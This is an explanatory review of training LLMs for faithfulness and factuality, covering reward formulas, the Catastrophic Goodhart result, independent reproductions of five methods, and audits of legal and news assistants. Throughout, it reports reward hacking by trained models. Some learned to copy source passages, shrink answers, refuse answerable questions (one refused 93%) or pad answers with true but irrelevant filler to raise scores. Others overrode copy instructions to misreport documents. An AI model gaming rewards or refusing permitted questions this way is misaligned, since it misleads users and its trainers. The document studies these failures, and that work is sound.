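In theory, the best model under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R / β), where R is the answer's reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.04, the usual value and the one in this study, an answer with a reward of 1 gains a factor of 148 over an answer with a reward of 0.8. With β at 0.4, the factor is only 1.65. The factor is the same whether the higher reward comes from careful writing or from copying, so a stronger penalty weakens both the improvement and the shortcut. Pham and colleagues argue this from the formula and did not train with larger weights.

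Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting version and giving responses no better than before.

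For example, suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/t² of producing a response with a reward above t, and training raises this probability to 10/t. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence, which the penalty limits, is about 0.08 if t is 1,000 and only 0.00015 if t is 1,000,000, so the penalty shrinks as the responses become more extreme. If their high rewards come from scoring errors, training raises the average reward without improving the responses.

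The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. It also doesn't strictly apply when the reward is the share of supported sentences, because that share can't exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues say a bounded reward prevents the effect. The two reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails, although one result on random text was ambiguous. The theorem is more relevant to measures without an upper limit, such as a sum of log probabilities over a long response.

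For light-tailed errors, training with a weak KL penalty provably raises true quality, but only if the errors are independent of quality. The errors in support scores are not. These scores overrate copied, empty and very short answers, which also tend to be less useful, so selecting for a high score favors those answers.

### Credit for the model's own sentences

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so good sentences raise the advantage of any copied ones in the same answer. Pham and colleagues calculated what GRPO would do to answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability it would change, it would reinforce 72.0% of the copied ones, only slightly lower than the 75.5% for those that were the model's own, not empty, and supported.

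Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. It is not copied from the passages.
2. The question alone does not support it.
3. The passages support it.

A sentence that passes gets a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0.26 when p is 0.6 and 0.85 when p is 0.9, so the model gets more credit for sentences to which the checker gives a high probability. The researchers then calculate advantages as GRPO does, but over all the sentences in the group instead of over whole answers.

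Suppose a group for the ticket question contains only four sentences. The first copies the rule for older tickets, the second is "You bought a day ticket", the third is "Tickets now last 48 hours", and the fourth is "A day ticket bought on 3 June lasts 24 hours." The first three each fail a test and get 0. If the checker gives the fourth a probability of 0.9, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58, regardless of which answers they came from. But "A day ticket bought in May lasts until midnight" could earn as much as the fourth, because none of the tests checks relevance.

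The researchers trained four models on two datasets and tested them on those two and three others. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five test sets. "Sentence reward" also scores sentences separately, but only on whether they are supported.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported (%) | Supported own sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
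| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Authored-sentence credit | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

The model with the lowest error rate declined to answer four out of five questions, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of answer quality. Across all 20 combinations of model and dataset, authored-sentence credit reduced the error rate by a median of 38%, compared with 31% to 36% for the other methods. The methods differed more in how much the models wrote. With authored-sentence credit, the number of supported sentences that the models wrote themselves rose in every combination, by a median of 46%.

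To check the result without an automatic judge, two annotators labeled one sentence that Llama-3.1-8B wrote before training and one it wrote after training for each of 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This relative reduction of 25% is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but smaller than the 38% measured with the LLM judge for the same model and dataset.

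The answers as a whole improved less clearly. Two LLM judges preferred them to the untrained models' answers 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The human annotators preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the old one in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, both LLM judges rated the models trained with the other three methods below the untrained ones.

The copy test only matches words, so a close paraphrase passes it. A correct refusal also earns no credit, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained ones had rightly declined. In 181 such cases, the LLM judge usually preferred the refusal, and the new answer won 32.3% of the comparisons. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and each competing method was trained only once.

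### The case for copying

Long and colleagues, in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, recommend copying from the source to reduce unsupported statements. A model can introduce errors when it rewrites a passage, while copying a sentence leaves little room for them and lets readers find it in the source. Long and colleagues compared six models' responses in RAGTruth and found fewer hallucinations from the models that copied more. With only six models, other differences in ability could explain the pattern, but the annotators' labels for single sentences also show it.

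Long and colleagues then used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copy a lot from the context, starting from only 365 questions. On FaithEval's false contexts, Llama-3-8B followed the context 92.8% of the time, against 80.2% for the best alternative. Training a model to copy evidently doesn't have to ruin its answers, since average accuracy over three models rose from 84.5% to 94.4% on multi-step questions with accurate contexts.

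The comparison on FaithEval is uneven because 241 of the training questions came from it. The researchers left those questions out of the test, but the model was still trained on the same kind of question. The training data also rewarded more than copying, because the researchers filtered the candidate answers for support, relevance to the question and fluency. Where they knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copying response and added wrong answers to the others. The model therefore also learned to reach the right conclusion, so the results don't isolate the effect of a preference for copying.

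These additions may explain why copying worked here and failed under plain GRPO. The reward R did not require the copied sentence to answer the question, so a model could earn the full reward by copying just one sentence. Copying can be the best choice when exact wording matters, as with a contract or a dosage, and Pham and colleagues accept that some applications call for quotation. But in the ticket example, response C quotes the wrong rule exactly. Copying a sentence also reproduces any error in the source, a risk that Long and colleagues acknowledge.

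### Short answers and refusals

Roit and colleagues considered the risk that a reward for support makes summaries less informative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar effect in two reasoning models. Their reward for a long answer was 1 if an LLM judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and for giving little information. They trained the models without a KL penalty.

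Like the gate in *MedAgent-R1*, this all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with 5 claims passes 77% of the time. The 0.2 penalty for an answer with no extra information reduces the short answer's expected reward to 0.57, which is still higher than the detailed answer's 0.49.

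After training, the share of MiMo-7B's answers that were fully supported rose from 35.0% to 79.4% on FACTS Grounding, a test with supplied documents, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4. Multiplying these counts by the share of claims that were supported gives about 12 supported and two unsupported claims per answer before training, and about five and 0.3 afterwards. The reader loses about seven supported claims to avoid fewer than two unsupported ones. Whether this makes the answers better depends on how many of the lost claims the reader needed, which the score doesn't measure.

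Wang and colleagues tried two further remedies. In the first, an LLM judge compared each answer with the untrained model's answer, and the new answer earned a point if the judge found it more informative. This didn't raise the number of claims. They suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the untrained model's longer ones contained so many errors. In the second, the reward included the number of claims divided by the number in the untrained model's answer, capped at 1. The model then wrote more claims but had the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers.

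Refusals can also raise the score. On FActScore's biography questions, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses with no false claim rose from 5% to 44% after training. But a refusal counts as correct because it contains no claims, and the trained model declined about 30% of these questions, so refusals may account for as many as 30 of those 44 percentage points. Declining is often the better response for a model that got most of its claims about these people wrong before training, but a refusal earns the same score when the model could have answered the question.

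The models also learned to decline questions sooner than they learned to answer them correctly. On short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly until later. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When all the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model did not decline any of the unanswerable questions, apparently because it had learned to respond to the instruction rather than to recognize when a question had no answer.

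### True but irrelevant claims

A reward that discourages short answers can encourage filler. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer open questions from memory and used VeriScore to check its claims against web search results. The measure is therefore factual accuracy, but the reward counts supported claims in the same way as a reward for support from documents. With S supported claims out of T, it is

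reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × relevance

The second term rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 9/11, or 0.82, on the first term. If the model adds five true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 14/16, or 0.88. The detail term also rises, so only the relevance term can penalize the filler. With μ at 0.1, the model loses more than it gains if the five extra claims cause the judge to prefer the other answer. But adding 14 such claims would raise the first term by slightly more than 0.1, so filler in a long answer could raise the total score even if the judge preferred the other answer.

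In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers also describe an extreme case, a model that answers every question by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article. Such a model would score very high for precision and detail.

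The table shows how the terms affected the results, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
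| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that many of the added claims were general facts that had little to do with the question. The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and reduced precision by only 1.6 points. A stronger detail term brought the problem back, and the researchers left detail out of the reward for their main model.

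DPO training on pairs ranked by precision gave a win rate of 37.8%, even though the two answers in each pair were similar in length. Matching the lengths evidently didn't prevent other kinds of decline.

The evidence for the relevance term depends entirely on language models. One version of VeriScore supplied the reward and another was used for the evaluation, and no people checked the answers. The reported win rate is also an average, and the main model won only 47.1% of comparisons on the hardest set of questions.

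### What a comparison with the true response would catch

None of these experiments rewarded long answers for agreeing with a full reference answer, but Pham and colleagues measured this agreement after training. For the three of their datasets that have reference answers, an LLM judge split each reference answer into key points and checked how many the response covered. The untrained models covered 45.0% of the points. Coverage fell to 42.0% after GRPO with a KL penalty and to 31.4% when the researchers added the copy penalty, although the reward rose in both cases. After training with authored-sentence credit, coverage was 46.8%.

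Claim recall against the true response would stop most of the shortcuts from earning a high score. An empty sentence or a refusal covers none of the true response's claims, and a very short answer covers few. Irrelevant claims don't raise recall, and they lower precision if evaluators also compare the response's claims with the true response. A copied sentence scores well only if it contains the true response's claims, so a good quotation would still be rewarded, but response C would get no reward.

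But a model trained on recall alone could raise its score by copying much more. If it pasted the whole ticket passage, it would state both rules, including the right one, and get a recall of 1, but the passenger would have to work out which rule applies. If it copied every retrieved document, it would cover the true response whenever any of them contained the answer. Taking the harmonic mean of recall and precision against the true response lowers the ticket answer's score to 0.67, because only one of its two rules matches.

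This kind of precision penalizes true details that are missing from the reference, so a model trained to raise it would learn to include only what reference writers usually include, and would write briefly if they did.

A model may also learn to guess, because recall gives a wrong answer the same score as a refusal. Developers can discourage this by subtracting points for claims that contradict the true response and by including unanswerable prompts whose true response is a refusal. A model that sees the same prompts many times could also memorize their answers and stop using the documents, and developers would notice this only if they tested it on new prompts.

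Developers who can't write true responses for all their training prompts could still write them for a small test set. In the plain GRPO run, exact match fell by 18 points as the reward approached its maximum. A drop that large would be obvious on a test set of 300 prompts.

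## Independent reproductions and audits of released systems

Most of the training results described so far come from the researchers who devised the methods. They chose the base model, training data, checker and test questions, and a reported gain may depend on any of these choices. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent reproduction of five methods for making responses more factual.

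### Five methods rebuilt

| Method | Training | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | SFT, then DPO | Share of claims that retrieved evidence supports |
| FactAlign | KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad | F1@100, plus labels for each sentence |
| KnowRL | SFT, then GRPO | +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal, −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for facts in the reasoning |
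| FactGRPO | SFT, then a variant of GRPO | Supported claims, detail and relevance |
| FAITH | SFT, then PPO | Whether the model seems to know the answer and whether its response reflects that |

FactGRPO is their name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Three of the five methods check claims against evidence retrieved by search, and the other two, KnowRL and FAITH, mainly compare short answers with a known answer. None of them rewards support from documents supplied with the question, but they count claims and refusals much as rewards for support do, so they can fail in the same ways.

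Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup and could not fully reproduce any of them. KnowRL's published gain did reappear, but it was hardly an improvement, because the trained model refused most questions. The original paper reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 of the questions and measured a rise from 2.00% to 5.71%. Their accuracy figures count only the questions a model answered, and the refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The untrained model answered 449 questions and got 9 right, while the trained model answered only 35 and got 2 right.

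The answer term of KnowRL's reward favors refusing unless the probability p of a correct answer is above 2/3, because attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average and refusing earns 1. In four of the five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In the fifth, which began with SFT and used the lower learning rate given in the paper, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The same reward can therefore produce very different refusal rates, depending on the starting model and the learning rate.

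A reproduction of FLAME found about half the published advantage in factual accuracy. On biographies, FLAME scored 2.6 points above a model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Most of the reproduced advantage came from the DPO stage, which lowered FLAME's score by 0.4 points and the ordinary model's by 2.3. The original paper also reported no loss of helpfulness, because an LLM judge preferred FLAME to the ordinary model 51.2% of the time. In the reproduction, that figure was 37.7%, although a newer judge and substitutes for unreleased reward models may explain part of the drop.

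FactAlign gave the most favorable result. Its released model made 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims per response, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for its base model, and F1@100 rose by 2.7 points. When Amatya and colleagues used the method to train a smaller model, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points instead of rising by the published 24.8. They had left out the general-purpose examples included in the original training data, and the original paper also reports a slight loss without them. The gain therefore seems to depend on that data as well as on the factuality reward.

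The other two tests were weaker. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of the published training steps. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell. The researchers had predicted a small gain and treat the run only as a test of the shorter training.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that PPO with its reward raised precision by 1.52 points over SFT on three sets of questions. The published average gain over four sets is 1.20 points, and the reproduction found 0.33. In the original results, the complete system gained about ten points, only a small part of which came from the reward. Most came from a later stage that corrects answers with retrieved documents, and the reproduction omitted this stage.

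### The five methods on one test

Amatya and colleagues then trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same prompts. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the long ones against web search results. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and results on about 490 biographies. The last two columns count only claims that a language model judged relevant to the prompt.

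| Training | TruthfulQA, right (%) | Claims per biography | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant only (%) | F1@K, relevant only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

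Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. One was FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which was high because the model's biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@K, with K set to 20. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers set K to 23, the median after they added the new FactGRPO model to the comparison.

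FAITH's answers were already three words long after SFT on short reference answers, before any reward was used. Across the four methods with a separate SFT stage, the later reward stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. Amatya and colleagues suggest that SFT had already set the format and length of the answers. The short training runs may matter just as much, since a model trained for fewer steps has less opportunity to change.

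They also scored each model's responses with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's responses higher than the FLAME-trained model's. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored the FLAME-trained model's responses higher, although none of the four tests showed a significant improvement from FLAME.

The evidence that FactGRPO learned to add filler is less clear. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies, and its reward rose with the number of such claims. But that rate was at the low end for methods that wrote full biographies, which ranged up to 46%, so this short run doesn't show that the reward produced more filler.

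### Choices that mattered more than training

Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision for all the models that wrote long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general factual prompts. These drops are larger than most of the differences between the models.

The source of evidence mattered even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but significantly above it with Wikipedia. The researchers would have reported one more success from the same responses if they had used Wikipedia for their main comparison.

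Other steps in the measurement were also unstable. When run twice on the same responses, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest. FAITH's precision on general prompts was 10.1% when responses without claims scored 0, and 78.1% when the researchers left those responses out.

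Two of the researchers checked VeriScore by labeling 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched 84% of those shared labels. Its agreement with each of them separately was 80% and 75%. The 84% doesn't show that VeriScore judges better than people, because it excludes the claims on which the two annotators disagreed.

Among the claims on which the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. As a reward, it would often give no credit for a supported claim, which could teach a model to prefer facts that are easy to find in a search. The relevance filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

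Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the common test, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the whole model. They also had to replace unreleased parts, and only one of the five teams had answered their questions. Given these limits, the study shows that developers can't assume the published gains will carry over to a new model with a modest budget, but it doesn't show that the methods fail at full scale.

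### What training has done to released models

Independent researchers can also test finished models, and some developers publish versions from each training stage. Zahraei and colleagues used these to investigate why models misreport documents whose claims they would reject. They compared 22 model versions from eight families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The table shows the faithfulness gap for two open models, which is the difference in how faithfully they summarize acceptable and unacceptable claims.

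| Faithfulness gap (points) | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

The gap grew most during DPO on general preferences. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, did little to close it. In a smaller training run of their own, Zahraei and colleagues found a gap of 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 12.1, so SFT can contribute almost as much as DPO.

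The researchers suspect that the preference data often marks a faithful summary of an unsafe document as the worse response. Their check of Tulu-3's reward model supports a milder claim, that it favored faithful responses less consistently on safety topics, where the models were least faithful. It preferred the faithful response in 78.6% of pairs on those topics and in 97.4% on subjective topics. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preference data, and another training method might learn the same behavior from the same data.

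Zahraei and colleagues also found the problem in tasks other than summarizing. They asked models for a one-sentence answer, a label stating whether the document supported a claim, or an almost word-for-word copy of the document's conclusion. The average gap on safety topics for 19 open models was about 31 points for answers and 33 for labels. Copying reduced the gap for most open models, but Claude's rose to 45.4 points. Copying is the clearest example of a model overriding an instruction, because the task leaves no room for an opinion about the claim.

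Asking models to reason first often made results worse. The gap for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap hardly changed, at 32.1 points, but its faithfulness fell sharply on both kinds of document, which the gap alone does not show. It faithfully summarized only 42.4% of the acceptable claims and 10.3% of the others, often treating the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

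A prompt that asked for faithfulness raised the overall rate by a median of 8.8 points but lowered it for five of the 15 models. These results come mostly from invented documents, so they show how training changed the models' behavior under test conditions. To find out how often products mislead users, auditors need to ask the kinds of questions users ask.

### Legal research tools in 2024

A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that tool and two other legal RAG products, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. The researchers preregistered over 200 legal questions, ran them between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a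 false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something.

Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so on just over a sixth. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which kept its rate down. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with more than two fifths for each of the other two tools. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, so they had more chances to contain an error.

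To check the grading, a fourth grader labeled 48 of the answers independently, and the final labels matched in 85.4% of cases.

Some of the mistakes would be hard for an automatic checker to catch. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land an offense, and cited the case in which the court had struck that law down. A checker that found the law's text in the ruling could mark the answer as supported, just as it would pass response C. Comparing the answer with a correct one written by a lawyer would expose the error immediately.

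LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in using these error rates, because the products appear to have changed since the test. The results still show that a product can retrieve from an authoritative database and misreport what it finds.

### News assistants in 2025

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest audits with human judges. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They used the free versions in late May and early June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and the handling of opinion.

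Journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing grade nearly measures faithfulness to the context, because the journalists checked whether the cited source supported the response's claims. But it also covers responses that cite no sources.

| Responses with a significant problem (%) | Any kind | Sourcing |
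|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |

Gemini's result accounts for much of the average. In one response about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it attributed a claim to Radio France but linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The Radio France item was satire, which Gemini presented as news. The wrong link may have come from the software that attaches citations, while using satire as evidence is a failure to judge the source. Both count as sourcing problems, but developers would have to fix them differently.

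The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since they compete with the assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their articles. Most prompts also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have caused some sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. Still, journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their own organization.

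An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, gives some idea of the trend. In that study, 51% of responses had a significant problem, compared with 37% of the BBC's responses in the second round. DW reports that almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content in the earlier study introduced factual errors. The refusal rate fell from 3% in the first round to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second. Fewer refusals can mean more useful answers, but the EBU warns that assistants may now attempt questions they can't answer well.

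### Tests of chatbots in 2026

More recent audits give widely different error rates because they use different questions and count different failures. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and Grok's rate was close to 52%. Forum AI also reported that answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Experts helped build that model, but some of the reported errors could still be grading mistakes, especially on recent events.

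NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more favorable result. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR reviewed the responses using NewsGuard's fact checks and found that chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

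This test checked whether a response rejected one known falsehood. A response could pass and still contain an unsupported detail or a bad citation, so the result doesn't contradict the EBU's findings on sourcing.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closest to comparing chatbots' responses with true ones. Fact checkers wrote benchmark answers to 22 questions, asked the chatbots those questions every day for ten weeks and labeled the responses by hand. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated figures or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

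TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes an accuracy test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok that began in mid-July 2026. In one example, several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. A checker given only an old web page would pass £8.86 as correct.

In another case, Gemini was asked how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The result, 12,210, wrongly includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both starting figures and the subtraction were correct, so an evaluator could find the mistake only by comparing the dates or knowing the right total.

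Repeating the questions daily also revealed errors that a single test could miss. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct year on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) and 2022 on others.

### From audit results to causes

Even a careful audit measures errors only on the questions its organizers chose. The EBU selected its main questions from those audiences had asked, but did not weight them by how often people ask them. In its audit, 48% of responses about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A service whose users mostly ask simple questions could therefore mislead people far less often than the audit's average would imply.

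Whether an error misleads anyone also depends on whether the reader checks it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports survey results from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in 2026, and 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to the original sources. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including people who don't use chatbots, so the rate among users must be higher. But 44% of users said they trust news from chatbots, which gives them little reason to open the sources.

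None of these product audits can show whether a faithfulness reward caused or prevented an error. An audited product combines a model with search software, hidden instructions and a system for displaying citations, and its developer can change any of these between tests. The fall from 51% to 37% in the BBC's results could come from better training, better search or both. Zahraei and colleagues could connect unfaithful summaries to particular training stages because the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 had published the intermediate models. To do the same for a commercial assistant, auditors would need its model from before and after training with the reward, and would have to run both versions on the same questions with the same search software.
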